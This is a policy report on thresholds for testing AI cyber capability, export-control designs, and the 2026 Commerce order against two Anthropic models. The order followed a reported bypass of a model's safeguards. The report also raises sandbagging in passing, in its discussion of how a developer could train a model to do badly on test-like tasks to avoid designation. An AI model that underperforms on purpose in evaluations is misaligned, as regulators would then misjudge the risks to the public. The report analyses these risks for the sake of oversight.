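Suppose officials designate any model that solves at least 60% of a set of 40 independent tasks, which means 24 or more. Take a model with a true rate of 55%, meaning that it would solve 55% of a very large supply of similar tasks. It belongs below the line, but it might be lucky with the 40 it gets. Its chance of solving exactly k of them is

P(k) = C(40, k) × 0.55^k × 0.45^(40 − k),

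where C(40, k) is the number of ways to pick k tasks out of 40. Adding up P(24), P(25) and so on to P(40) gives 0.32, so officials would wrongly designate this model about 32% of the time.

An approximation shows where the number comes from. The model solves 22 tasks on average, with a standard deviation (the typical random variation) of √(40 × 0.55 × 0.45), or about 3.1 tasks. The cutoff is between 23 and 24, 1.5 tasks above the average. That is about half a standard deviation, and a score will be at least that far above average by chance about a third of the time. By the same calculation, a model with a true rate of 65% scores 23 or fewer, and so avoids designation, about 20% of the time. This error is rarer because the model's average of 26 is 2.5 tasks from the cutoff.

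With 160 tasks, a model needs to solve 96 to reach the threshold. The 55% model solves 88 on average, with a standard deviation of about 6.3. The line between failing with 95 and passing with 96 is at 95.5, which is 7.5 tasks, or 1.2 standard deviations, above that average. The chance of wrongful designation falls to about 12%, and the chance of missing the 65% model falls to about 8%. Improving accuracy takes many more tasks, because quadrupling their number only halves the random variation in the percentage score.

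Officials could save some of those tasks by retesting only the models with unclear results. Suppose they designate a model that solves 28 or more of the first 40 and clear one that solves 20 or fewer. A score from 21 to 27 falls in a grey zone, and the model takes a second test of 160 new tasks, which alone decides the matter at the old threshold of 96. The 55% model has a 3.9% chance of scoring 28 or more at the first stage and a 64.6% chance of landing in the grey zone. Its total chance of wrongful designation is

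0.039 + 0.646 × 0.116 ≈ 0.11.

| | 40 tasks | 160 tasks | 40 tasks, then 160 more for grey-zone scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% model wrongly designated | 32% | 12% | 11% |
| 65% model missed | 20% | 8% | 9% |
| Average number of tasks for either of these models | 40 | 160 | 143–144 |
| Average number of tasks for a model with a true rate of 40% | 40 | 160 | 52 |

For models this close to the line, the grey zone is about as accurate as giving every model 160 tasks, and it uses only slightly fewer tasks. It saves more when a model is clearly on one side of the line. A model with a true rate of 40% reaches the second stage only about 7% of the time, so testers can keep most of their unused tasks for the models that need them. Saving tasks is useful because each new one takes expert time to build, and a developer may learn something about a task once its model has attempted it.

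Drafters still have to decide how to treat a model while it waits for the second test. Delaying its release costs the developer some sales. Releasing it before the test is a small risk if the developer runs the model on its own computers, because the developer can add restrictions later, but a large risk if the developer is about to publish the weights.

Officials could also move the line. If 22 successes out of 40 were enough for designation, they would miss the 65% model only about 7% of the time, but they would wrongly designate the 55% model about 57% of the time. Moving the line reduces one error only by increasing the other. A lower line would be easier to justify for open-weight models, where a miss can't be undone.

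The calculation assumes independent tasks, and real ones often come in families. Suppose the 40 tasks consist of ten groups of four, each group built on the same piece of software, and that results within a group have a correlation of 0.5. By a standard formula, the set then contains only as much information as

40 / (1 + (4 − 1) × 0.5) = 16

independent tasks. A tester who reported the larger number would be giving officials too much confidence in the result.

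Developers shouldn't control the retests either. If a developer could run the 40-task test three times with fresh tasks and submit the lowest score, a model with a true rate of 65% would have a 49% chance of avoiding designation, up from 20% with a single test.

Rating mistakes near the line aren't very serious for public safety, since a model that solves 65% of the tasks is only somewhat more dangerous than one that solves 55%. They matter more to the companies, because one company can launch its model while the other has to wait. That is a good reason to allow appeals and to avoid attaching very heavy consequences to a single line.

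### Outside assessors and published criteria for partners

In October the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) proposed two changes to how officials carry out the June order. The first deals with the NSA's double role. If the same office writes the standard and decides who meets it, nobody outside can catch its mistakes. The proposal would have the Pentagon appoint as third-party assessors federally funded research and development centres, such as MITRE's national security centre, MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute. These centres work for the government under long-term agreements but are not part of it.

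Those agreements restrict outside work, so the centres don't depend on money from the developers whose models they would assess. Agencies with security clearance would still make the final decision. This arrangement would follow FedRAMP, the federal programme for approving cloud services, in which an assessor checks a service's security and an official then decides whether the government may use it.

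The centres would be independent of developers but much less independent of the government, because the Pentagon, which includes the NSA, would choose and pay the assessors. A centre that told the NSA its threshold was badly designed would be criticising part of its main customer. The assessors would probably catch technical errors, such as a broken grader or a misconfigured server. They would be a weaker check if the NSA wanted a model rated high so that it could use the model itself, or rated low to avoid annoying an important supplier. Sending the assessors' reports to CISA and the relevant congressional committees as well would help.

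The proposal accepts that an extra assessor takes time and money, but calls this manageable because the centres already have Pentagon contracts, secure buildings and technical staff. Those would avoid most of the start-up delay, but each review would still take time. In a 30-day window, an assessor might spend five days installing the model, ten testing it and five writing a report, which leaves ten days for the agencies to decide and none for a retest or an appeal. Computing would take little of the testing time, since a full run through AISI's hardest simulated network took a median of about 15 hours. Writing the test tasks takes months, so the centres would have to finish a large stock of them before any model arrived.

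If the assessor extended the review two weeks past the 30 days, trusted partners would get the model two weeks later and, with open-weight models about five months behind, lose roughly a tenth of their head start. That delay seems justified to catch a serious error, but not for every routine update. The June order's short window also has a drawback, because a review can be too brief to find the danger, as the Congressional Research Service warned in July. The best way to save time would be to begin the review while the model is still in training, as the order allows, and use the last month to check what has changed.

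In late September, the Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) had suggested using private auditing firms as assessors after a formal accreditation process. Developers that opted in would pay fees to a federal clearinghouse, which would assign the auditors so that no company could pick its own. This would bring in more testers and make them less dependent on the Pentagon. But the clearinghouse doesn't exist yet, and its auditors would need security clearances before they could work with the NSA's test. The research centres could start the classified work sooner, and accredited firms would suit public tests that several companies share.

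The other October proposal concerns trusted partners. The order has developers and officials choose them together but doesn't specify how. In June, Commerce simply authorized the release of Anthropic's models to specific partners, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). An organisation left off such a list can't tell what it would have to change to be added. The Federation of American Scientists wants NIST to consult the NSA and CISA and publish criteria based on an applicant's function.

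Criteria based on function could favour different organisations from those a developer would pick by reputation. Two volunteers who maintain a compression library used in thousands of products do more for everyone's security than a large retailer with a far bigger security team. NIST could ask whether an applicant maintains widely used software or protects an essential service, whether it can repair the flaws it finds, and whether it can keep the model away from outsiders. The volunteers might fail the last condition, so a sensible rule would let them qualify by using the model on the developer's computers or through a better-protected partner.

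Published criteria would also show attackers what to imitate. A criminal group could set up a plausible security firm, so NIST would have to ask for evidence that is hard to fake, such as years of accepted fixes to open-source software. It would also have to explain when a partner loses its status and decide whether foreign companies can qualify. A British company may maintain software that American hospitals rely on, and excluding it would leave those hospitals less safe.

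### Four designs

Drafters could combine these choices in many ways. Four designs cover most of the range, and each has a different weak point.

| Design | Who would have to act | Effect on defenders | Effect on open-weight developers | How a developer could game it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One threshold | The White House could publish it; Congress would have to make it binding | Everyone gets models below the line; only partners get those above it | They can publish below the line; above it they must hold back, unless the rule exempts them | Aim for a score just under the line |
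| Several tiers | The same, plus the agencies that would define each tier's duties | Verified defenders can use models in the middle | The middle tier is of little use, because nobody can check who downloads weights | Dispute the wording that separates the tiers |
| Rating relative to what is freely available | An office that keeps testing open models from every country | Restrictions end when attackers have equal tools | Small advances pass; large ones are caught | Raise the baseline or wait for someone else to |
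| Entry on the export control list | BIS, by regulation | Most Americans keep access; defenders abroad may need a licence | Published weights generally fall outside | Fit the product into a less restricted category |

A single threshold is the simplest option to explain and the closest to what the June order already contains, but it would make a small difference in score matter too much. A security firm could use a model that solves 59% of the tasks without any formalities, then lose access to the next version because it solves 61%. The sharp change in rules also gives the developer more reason to keep its model's score below the threshold. The company could submit an early version, train the model to do badly on tasks that resemble the test, or launch it with weak tools and add strong ones a month later. Rating the model's weights with the best available tools would address the last tactic,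 and a retest after release would help with the other two.

Misrating a borderline model does less harm if the guidance sets several tiers instead of a single threshold. Suppose models in the lowest tier can carry out known attacks on poorly protected systems, those in the middle tier can write exploits for known flaws in current software, and those in the top tier can find and exploit new flaws in hardened systems without help. At the lowest tier, a developer might only have to watch for misuse. It might have to verify its users' identities at the middle tier and limit access to approved partners at the top. A hospital's security contractor could then use a middle-tier model after an identity check, while a single strict threshold might have denied the contractor access.

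The tiers would create more boundaries to argue about, and the most important would depend on how terms like "hardened" are defined. OpenAI and Irregular already seem to disagree over what counts as a hardened target. If the top tier is much more burdensome, a developer will tend to classify the system its model broke into as not quite hardened. A published list of reference targets, each with a stated version and configuration, would make that harder to do, though officials would have to replace the targets often.

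A middle tier that relied on identity checks would be of little use to open-weight developers, who can't carry them out. The government could instead ask them for something feasible, such as delaying publication for 60 days while maintainers use the model to repair their software. The developers would lose some of their advantage over rivals but could keep their business model.

Another way to rate a model is by whether it materially expands what an adversary could do with tools that are already available. Hoefer calls this the incremental-risk approach. If attackers can download something equally good, restricting the model imposes costs on American companies and their customers while denying attackers very little. The opposing argument, which Hoefer considers harder to dismiss than its critics admit, is that no government can take back a capability once it has spread, so waiting for proof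 that a model gives attackers something new may mean acting too late.

Suppose officials covered any model that scored at least five points above the best open-weight model on Epoch AI's cyber index. In October the best open-weight model was GLM-5.3, which scored 160, so the threshold would have been 165. The rule would have covered Claude Mythos Preview, which scored exactly 165, and Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, which scored 171, but not GPT-5.5, which scored 162. If someone then published an open-weight model that scored 167, the threshold would rise to 172 and the three covered models would immediately fall outside the rule.

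That may be the right result if the newly published model is available to attackers. But it lets the least careful developer in the world set the standard for everyone else. It also misses gradual change. An open-weight developer that published a model four points above the previous best every few months would never be covered, and after five releases attackers would have a tool 20 points stronger. Drafters could prevent this with a fixed upper limit that applies whatever else is available, although the limit would face the same objection that a restriction achieves little once others have the capability.

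The design also demands the most from officials. They have to know what the best open models, including Chinese ones, can do at any given time, and decide whether a model counts as available if running it takes expensive hardware. Hoefer doubts that the agencies have the technical capacity and expects them to drift towards rating capability alone because it is easier. The doubt is reasonable, though CAISI's joint test of Kimi K3 with AISI shows that the government can measure an important Chinese model around the time of its release. Testing models continuously would take more people.

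Lawyers would be most familiar with an entry on the export control list. As IAPS's *Evaluating LLM Capabilities for Commodity Classification* explains, each entry has a code of at least five characters, starting with a number for the general category and a letter for the type of product. An exporter compares its product with the entries to find out whether it needs a licence. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has tried this with models once, in the entry it removed in November. In its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), BIS required a licence to send the most advanced closed weights to anyone in any country, and planned to judge applications by the destination, the model's performance and the recipient's security. BIS noted there that the Export Control Reform Act calls for "transparent, predictable, and timely" rules, which developers now lack.

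A new entry could use measured cyber capability where the old one used computing. S&P Global notes that the State, Defense and Energy departments review licence applications, so no single office would decide. Review would also cause delays. IAPS reports that exporters surveyed by the Center for Strategic and International Studies in April 2026 said licences were taking longer. A software maker in Germany that needed the model to repair a flaw could still be waiting when attackers found the flaw. American defenders would mostly be unaffected, except that letting a foreign employee use controlled technology inside the United States can count as an export to that person's country.

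Export rules generally don't cover technology that is already public, so under the entry a company could also need a licence to share a model with one trusted customer in Canada but not to publish the model's weights online for anyone to download. Drafters who wanted to close that gap would have to restrict publication itself, a much larger step that raises questions about free speech.

Companies also adjust to whatever an entry measures. BIS expected this in its November rule on foreign data centres, which requires a licence above a certain amount of computing for customers based in China and some other countries. The rule adds up the capacity of linked centres, so operators can't avoid the requirement by spreading the work over several sites. Even so, Morrison Foerster advised operators with several sites to consider whether to separate the computing that serves those customers. An entry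 for models would need a similar rule to cover a developer that split one strong system into several weaker models and sold them as a set.

### What the intrusion-software controls can teach

Governments have tried before to control hacking tools without harming the people who defend against them. In 2013 the states in the Wassenaar Arrangement agreed to control "intrusion software", roughly meaning code that gets past a computer's protections to take data or change how a program runs. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Information Security Controls* (2021) reports that the bureau proposed an American version in May 2015 and received almost 300 comments. Critics said that the text covered far more than intended, that it would require licences for much legitimate security work, and that its control on technology for developing such software could cripple research.

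A broad rule could interfere with security research. Someone who finds a flaw in a foreign company's product often has to email that company a working attack to prove it, and under such a rule that email could be an unlicensed export.

The United States went back to the other states and got the text changed in December 2017, instead of having BIS repair its draft. The new wording focused on tools that command and control intrusion software, and it excluded technology exchanged to disclose a flaw or respond to an attack. Akin Gump's *U.S. Department of Commerce Implements New Export Controls* points out that the resulting American rule controls the systems for generating, commanding or delivering intrusion software and some of the technology for developing it, but not the software itself.

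The rules protect researchers partly through a definition and partly through an exception, and the definition works better. The relevant entry does not cover technology shared to disclose a flaw, whoever receives it. For controlled items, an exporter can use a licence exception called Authorized Cybersecurity Exports, but only after checking the destination, whether the recipient is a government or belongs to a favoured group, and whether there is reason to know that the recipient will use the item on systems without their owners' permission. DLA Piper's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2021) calls the exception "highly fact-specific" and therefore limited to a narrow set of transactions. A large security company can pay somebody to go through the conditions, but a lone researcher may decide not to send the file. Drafters of guidance for AI models should therefore put ordinary defensive work outside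 the definition wherever they can.

The new rule also had a gap, because products with certain encryption features stayed in older encryption entries, which had their own licence exception. *Applying Commerce Dept.'s New Cybersecurity Export Rule* (Soliman, De and Nadadur, 2022) reports that BIS added a matching restriction on harmful uses to that exception in May 2022 to close a potential loophole. Such a gap can matter even when everyone acts in good faith, because exporters look for the category with the fewest conditions. Public comment helps officials find these gaps early, but there has been no public comment on the White House's AI framework.

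The comparison fails, however, because the Wassenaar entries depend on an item's purpose. They cover items specially designed or modified for work with intrusion software. Nobody designs a general AI model for that alone, and the same model may explain a tax form, check a hospital's code and write an exploit within an hour. The exclusions for research also depend on purpose. They work when two known parties exchange information about a known flaw, but the developer of an AI model often can't tell who is asking or why.

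Scale is another difference. When BIS wrote the 2021 rule, it counted 980 shipments in the previous year under the entries that the rule changed. It expected 120 of them, worth about $1.9 million, to need a licence application. Officials can read that many applications, but not all the requests that a popular model answers in a minute, so any licence would have to cover a customer or a whole service. Unlike a seller of hacking tools, who usually loses control at delivery, the developer of a closed model can watch how customers use it and cut them off.

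Other members of the Wassenaar Arrangement apply similar rules to their own companies, but China, where the strongest open-weight models come from, is not a member. American guidance would bind American developers, but a foreign substitute would be available a few months later.

The biggest problem with copying this history is that more than eight years passed between the agreement of 2013 and March 7, 2022, when the American rule took effect. Some of that delay improved the text, but a threshold for AI models can be out of date in eight months. Drafters could put who decides, what each level triggers and how to appeal into a formal rule with public comment, since those parts change more slowly. The tasks and the passing score could go into an annex that the testers update every few months, with a published explanation whenever they change the threshold.

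## The June 2026 export-control order against two Anthropic models

In June 2026 the Commerce Department used export law to restrict two Anthropic models, without a published threshold, a retest or an appeal. A separate order issued ten days earlier had given officials until August to finish a secret test, but Commerce did not wait for it. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) describes Commerce's action as the first time the government had enforced export controls on access to an AI model.

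### Eighteen days

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, the less restricted version of the same model, on Tuesday, June 9. At 5:21 p.m. Eastern time that Friday, the company received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a reprint of a Bloomberg story, reports that Lutnick ordered Anthropic to get a licence before giving either model to any foreign national anywhere, and threatened criminal and civil penalties. He cited laws on civilian technology that a hostile military's spies could use, but did not explain why these models needed restricting.

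In export law, a "foreign person" is roughly anyone who is not an American citizen or lawful permanent resident. The letter therefore covered a programmer in Toronto, an Indian engineer on a work visa at a bank in Ohio, and some of Anthropic's own researchers. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it cut off all its customers that night, including Americans. *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Spencer Fane, says the company had roughly 90 minutes to comply.

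Anthropic could apply for licences through an online portal, according to Heal Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5*. That procedure works for a company shipping chips to a known buyer, but it was of little use for a service that had hundreds of millions of users by Anthropic's count.

Anthropic's technical staff met Commerce officials on June 15, and Bloomberg published the letter the next day. Lutnick sent a second letter on June 26. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that this letter let Anthropic give Mythos 5 to listed organisations and their foreign employees, and to its own foreign employees. Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time". Fable 5 stayed restricted until Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models on June 30. It went back on sale worldwide on July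 1.

Some former users of Mythos 5 did not regain access immediately. On the day the controls ended, Anthropic said it was still coordinating with the government to widen access among its American and foreign partners. The company no longer needed a licence to do this, so officials apparently kept some influence over who got the model after their order ended.

### Two accounts of the danger

Officials and Anthropic agree that researchers at Amazon reported a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. The officials' account comes mainly from David Sacks, whom Rozenshtein quotes, and from an unnamed official in Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI*. Anthropic gave its account in two posts, *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) on the day of the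 letter and *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) on the day the controls ended.

| Point in dispute | Officials | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| How serious the bypass was | It enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon" | It was narrow and exposed a few minor, known flaws |
| Whether other models could do the same | They published no comparison | Several weaker models could |
| What happened before the letter | Anthropic refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model | The government gave only verbal evidence of a narrow bypass |
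| Why Commerce acted | As a last resort, because the company put its product ahead of safety | Because of a misunderstanding |

On June 12, Anthropic mentioned only a small number of simple flaws. On June 30 it gave a somewhat more serious account, adding that Fable had also written code demonstrating how to exploit one of them, which usually takes more skill than spotting a flaw. But Anthropic then tested eight other models, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, and all of them could produce the same demonstration.

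This comparison is good evidence about what Amazon's researchers found, but weaker evidence about what a more determined attacker could have found by starting from the same bypass. Unlike the weaker models, Fable had Mythos's abilities behind its safeguards, so officials could reasonably worry about a small gap in those safeguards even if the first result obtained through it was harmless.

Anthropic responds that it sets Fable's filters to block many requests that are probably safe, so someone can bypass a safeguard without getting dangerous help. Before the launch, Anthropic, the US government, Britain's AISI and private testers spent thousands of hours in total attacking the safeguards. None of them found a "universal" bypass, meaning one that opens up a wide range of dangerous abilities. The public evidence favors Anthropic's account, though the company was judging its own product and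 officials may have had classified evidence.

Journalists also reported other motives. The official who spoke to Axios wanted the model locked down until the government had strengthened its own defences, perhaps within weeks. Hoefer mentions a single-source report that officials feared a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos and might copy its abilities, though Anthropic says nobody raised this with the company. Officials had also considered export controls a few weeks earlier, after Anthropic gave Mythos to a South Korean telecommunications company. They held off when Anthropic revoked that company's access, according to *Lawmakers demand answers on the administration’s Anthropic restrictions* (Duncan, 2026).

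These motives call for different remedies. Anthropic could fix a bypass with a better filter, but a filter would not keep out a partner that officials distrusted. Only more time would help the government repair its own systems. Because Lutnick gave no reason in his first letter, Anthropic had to find out in negotiations what would end the restriction.

### What changed before access returned

Anthropic's main technical change was a new classifier, a small AI system that screens requests and answers. Anthropic says the classifier blocks more than 99% of attempts to use the technique that Amazon reported. It also blocks more of the harmless requests made during ordinary coding and debugging, which hinders defenders.

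CAISI, Commerce's testing centre, examined both the old and the new safeguards. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers agreed that the safeguards were "extraordinarily strong". Anthropic doesn't say how many times CAISI tried to get past them, what computing budget it had or how often it succeeded, so readers can't tell how hard it tried. The praise also covers the old safeguards, which makes it harder to understand why Fable needed the new classifier to return.

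It is also unclear what testing supported the original order. S&P Global reports that Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House hearing on July 14 that the letter was based on "our evaluation of the risks of the dissemination of the model". Asked whether BIS had done its own analysis, he pointed to CAISI. Neither Kessler nor Lutnick has published a CAISI finding from before June 12 on Amazon's report.

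Mythos 5 came back first, although it had fewer safeguards and its users did not need a bypass. That sequence makes sense if officials were worried about who had the model. In the June 26 letter, Lutnick said Commerce had evaluated "diversion risks", the danger that a permitted user passes technology to a forbidden one. He lifted the controls on Fable four days later, once Anthropic had built the new classifier, which fits a concern about safeguards. Officials probably had both worries. Lutnick's public explanation was vaguer. According to Fortune (2026), he wrote on X that the government had worked with Anthropic to ensure Fable's "alignment" with American interests.

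Anthropic also promised to look for and address security risks, work with the government on protocols and standards for releases, and report malicious activity, according to Spencer Fane's account of Lutnick's June 30 letter. Anthropic went further in its own post, offering officials earlier access to models that advance abilities relevant to national security, and to their safeguards, and promising staff and computing for government testing. These commitments resemble the voluntary review in the June order, but they are less voluntary for Anthropic because Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the licence requirement "should Anthropic fail to adhere to its commitments".

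### The legal grounds

BIS uses an "is informed" letter to tell one company privately that it needs a licence for certain transactions. The letter bypasses the published control list, and the requirement applies at once, without public rulemaking. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* says that Commerce has sent such letters fairly regularly to American makers of chips and chip-making equipment, naming customers in China that might be involved in weapons programmes. The letters often come shortly before a public rule on the same subject.

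Lutnick's letter cited two legal authorities. One was 15 C.F.R. 744.22, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) rule titled *Restrictions on exports, reexports, and transfers (in-country) to certain military-intelligence end uses*, which dates from January 2021. Its general rule forbids a company to export any covered item without a licence if it knows that the item is for military intelligence in a listed country, such as China, Russia, Belarus or Venezuela. Under paragraph (b), BIS can also require a licence by notice when it sees an unacceptable risk that an item will end up in such use, even if the exporter knows nothing about it.

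Mayer Brown thinks the models' reported hacking abilities give Commerce some factual basis for finding that risk. The letter's scope is much harder to justify, because the regulation concerns listed countries and Lutnick restricted every foreign person. Commerce could reply that a Russian intelligence officer can open an account through a front company in France. That is true, but the same argument would support a worldwide restriction on almost any useful online service, and it does little to explain why a Canadian engineer at Anthropic should lose access to the model they help build.

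The second source was 50 U.S.C. 4817(b)(1), part of the Export Control Reform Act. According to the text on govinfo, the government's publications site, it requires the commerce secretary to control technology "identified pursuant to subsection (a)" and allows interim controls, "such as by informing a person that a license is required". Under subsection (a) of *Requirements to identify and control the export of emerging and foundational technologies*, the president sets up and leads a continuing process in which Commerce, Defense, Energy, State and other agencies identify emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The process must include a period for public comment.

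Read in order, these provisions seem to require officials to identify a technology before the secretary controls it. Officials have not publicly shown that they did this for Anthropic's models. Kessler told the House committee that the letter had not gone through an interagency review and did not need one, because the departments that review licence applications don't have to approve "is informed" letters. That may be a good answer under the 2021 regulation, but it doesn't explain how Commerce met the statute's separate requirement to identify the technology. Commerce's best reply is probably that an interim control would be pointless if it had to wait for months of public comment. But the statute could also mean that officials identify a technology first and use interim controls while they write the detailed rules.

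### Weights, outputs and access

Even with a valid ground, Commerce can require a licence only if something counts as an export or transfer. An export usually crosses a border, but a "deemed export" happens inside the United States. If a company releases controlled technology or source code to a foreign person there, the law treats it as an export to the country where that person most recently held citizenship or permanent residency. If a German engineer at Anthropic's San Francisco office opened a file of controlled weights, the law would treat that as an export to Germany. Whether Commerce can require a licence for Fable and Mythos therefore also depends on what Anthropic "releases" and to whom.

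**Weights** are the easiest case for Commerce. Rozenshtein calls them "the actual technology item itself". But Anthropic's customers never receive the weights, so a control on them would mostly affect the company's foreign employees, possibly shutting out some of the researchers needed to repair the safeguards. Mayer Brown also questions the letter's claim to control the models themselves, because the statute defines "technology" as information necessary to develop, produce or use some other item, and Lutnick did not identify one.

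**Outputs** fit the word "release" better, since a user receives the model's answer. Suppose Mythos wrote detailed instructions for building a tool that generates and delivers intrusion software. Export rules already control some technology for developing such tools, so sending that answer to a foreign customer could be an export. The same rules exclude information that people share to disclose a flaw, which would exempt many answers to defenders. Under this theory, Commerce could control certain answers, but it could not easily justify banning the whole model unless officials could show that Anthropic's filters failed to separate the dangerous answers from the rest. The letter did not mention particular outputs.

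Lutnick restricted **access**, which is the weakest case for export controls. As Reddie (2026) writes in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, "What crosses borders is access to capability rather than possession of technology." In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, which were still on its website in June, BIS said that using software remotely is not an export if the user gets no technology or source code. In a 2016 rule, it added that being able to access technology does not by itself count as a release. Congress has been considering a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that many lawmakers thought BIS lacked this power.

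Commerce's strongest counterargument is distillation, in which someone asks a model a huge number of questions and trains a new model on the answers. A competitor could acquire part of Fable's ability this way without ever seeing its weights, and Anthropic has accused Chinese laboratories of doing this to its models. The Harvard Law Review essay responds by comparing distillation to reverse-engineering ordinary software. Computers run object code, which people mostly can't read. A skilled engineer can sometimes work backwards from it to something like the readable source code that programmers write, yet BIS does not treat giving object code to a foreigner in the United States as a deemed export. It would be odd to treat chatbot answers more strictly, given how much work distillation takes. The comparison is less reassuring as policy, because a model that is easy to copy through its answers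 could spread abroad without anything that legally counts as an export.

A broad meaning of "release" would also cause Commerce a problem with Fable, because export rules generally exempt published software and technology. If every answer counted as a release of the model, Anthropic could argue that it had already published Fable by offering it to the general public. Commerce might reply that a paid service with filters is not publication. Anthropic would have a much weaker claim to the exemption for Mythos, since only selected partners could use it.

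Other legal routes had problems too. The Diffusion Rule's category for model weights, which BIS was not enforcing, did not cover access. The Treasury's sanctions powers can reach cloud services, as some Russia sanctions already do, but the Harvard Law Review essay points out that the sanctions statute bars restrictions on "informational materials", and the Treasury has no equivalent of an "is informed" letter. Mayer Brown suggests using 0Y521, a temporary category for technologies not yet on the control list. BIS would have to publish the technical limits for an entry in that category, so other developers could check their own models against them, but the entry would not settle whether access is an export.

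### The reaction from security experts and Congress

Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, organised an open letter asking Lutnick to lift the order. It had more than 40 signatures by the evening of June 14 (Axios, *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model*, 2026) and nearly 150 two days later (Axios, *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders*, 2026). In *An Open Letter on Transparent AI Cyber Protections*, the signatories describe Mythos-class models as very good at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good". They argue that the order took useful tools from defenders while Chinese open-weight models were only months behind.

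Those two arguments are slightly in tension, because if other models are about as good as Mythos, defenders lost less than the letter implies. The signatories are most convincing on the narrower point that Amazon's finding involved ordinary defensive work, which they could judge from daily experience with several companies' models. They disagreed among themselves about whether AI needs regulation, but asked that any rules rest on scientific evaluations, come from a democratic process, give companies time to fix problems, and go no further than public safety requires.

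On June 18, two Democrats and two Republicans in the U.S. House of Representatives sent Lutnick twelve questions in *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026). They asked which technical evaluations supported the decision, whether other models had the same ability, and what Anthropic would have to do to get the order lifted. They also asked whether officials had first given the company the facts and a chance to fix the problem. Officials and Anthropic disagree on the last point, and dated records of their conversations would help settle it.

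Five members of the U.S. Senate (2026) wrote to the administration on August 3, after the controls had ended. They accepted that the danger might have been real, but objected to "opaque, ad hoc, or unpredictable" decisions and asked how a company could rebut such a decision. They worried most that customers would turn to Chinese models if an American one could suddenly become unavailable. As evidence, they noted that the share price of one blacklisted Chinese laboratory had roughly doubled after the suspension. The rise suggests some investors expected the laboratory to benefit, but it doesn't show that customers switched.

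Many critics thought the government should have a power like this. Anthropic said on the day of the letter that officials should be able to block unsafe releases through a "transparent, fair, clear" process set out in statute. Hoefer also sees a legitimate role for the government in restricting some models. Rozenshtein finds the legal authority plausible but calls the order "standardless". Kessler told Congress that the controls were a step towards objective standards for the whole government. When asked whether the administration would publish rules for the industry, he said, "I think that's going to happen" (Swift, 2026, *Export limits on Anthropic LLMs a step toward industry standards*).

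### Deciding without a published rating

Commerce acted three days after the models went on sale, and both were offline within hours. Ordinary rulemaking could not have moved that fast. If the bypass had been as dangerous as Sacks believed, a slower response would have given attackers more time to use it. The order worked because Anthropic ran the models on computers it controlled and criminal penalties left the company little choice but to comply.

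A published standard would not have to slow such an order, because Commerce could give its reasons and arrange a retest after issuing it. Anthropic instead learned much of what officials wanted through eighteen days of private talks in which its customers had no part. Spencer Fane now advises companies that depend on AI to write contracts that cover what happens if government action suddenly makes a model unavailable.

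Nobody outside the government could tell how serious a bypass had to be to justify the order. Anthropic warned that applying the standard to everyone would "essentially halt all new model deployments". That would be true if any bypass were enough to justify an order, since the company believes every developer's safeguards have narrow gaps. But Lutnick never said that any bypass was enough, and officials may have had a much higher standard in mind.

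Anthropic has since begun drafting a severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It would score a bypass on how much ability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily attackers could use it, and how easily others could discover it. By Anthropic's account, Amazon's finding would score low on the first two. The company has not published enough to score the others, and it might have reason to withhold some details while a bypass still works. Companies shouldn't have the final word on a scale when a high score would require them to withdraw their own products, but officials could adopt a version of it and state which scores justify a suspension.

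Commerce has not shown that it treated comparable models alike. It took no public action against GPT-5.5, which, according to Anthropic, could reproduce Amazon's results. Rozenshtein wrote on June 15 that the government reportedly had no plans for similar controls on other models with comparable cyber abilities. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* reports that on June 26, the day Lutnick partly eased the controls on Mythos, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a small group of government-approved partners. Access to both models was restricted, but OpenAI had agreed to a request, while Anthropic was under an order backed by criminal penalties.

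The government may have had legitimate reasons for treating Anthropic's model differently from GPT-5.5. Anthropic's model was probably more capable, and officials say they turned to export law only after Anthropic refused to cooperate. Refusal may be a reasonable ground for an emergency order, but it doesn't show how dangerous the model is. Relying on it also invites suspicion about the government's motives, because the Pentagon had already blacklisted Anthropic after a dispute over military use of its models, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the export order. With a published rating, Commerce could have answered that suspicion by showing that Fable crossed a threshold that GPT-5.5 did not.

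Kessler linked cooperation to export controls fairly directly at the July hearing. Asked how the government could get the next developer to come forward voluntarily, he said companies now knew that BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not follow the path in the June order.

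## What the court cases can and cannot settle

A week before the June order ended, an Anthropic customer asked a judge to decide whether export law gives BIS the tools that Kessler described. That suit is one of four disputes in the courts over powerful AI models, and the dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon has produced two cases. None of the plaintiffs has asked a court to decide how good a model must be at hacking before it gets special treatment.

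| Case | Court | Main claim | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legion LegalTech v. United States | Federal district court, Washington | The export order went beyond Commerce's powers | Filed June 23; no reported ruling |
| Protect Democracy Project v. Office of the National Cyber Director | Federal district court, Washington | The government must release its AI framework | Every record withheld on October 30; no reported ruling |
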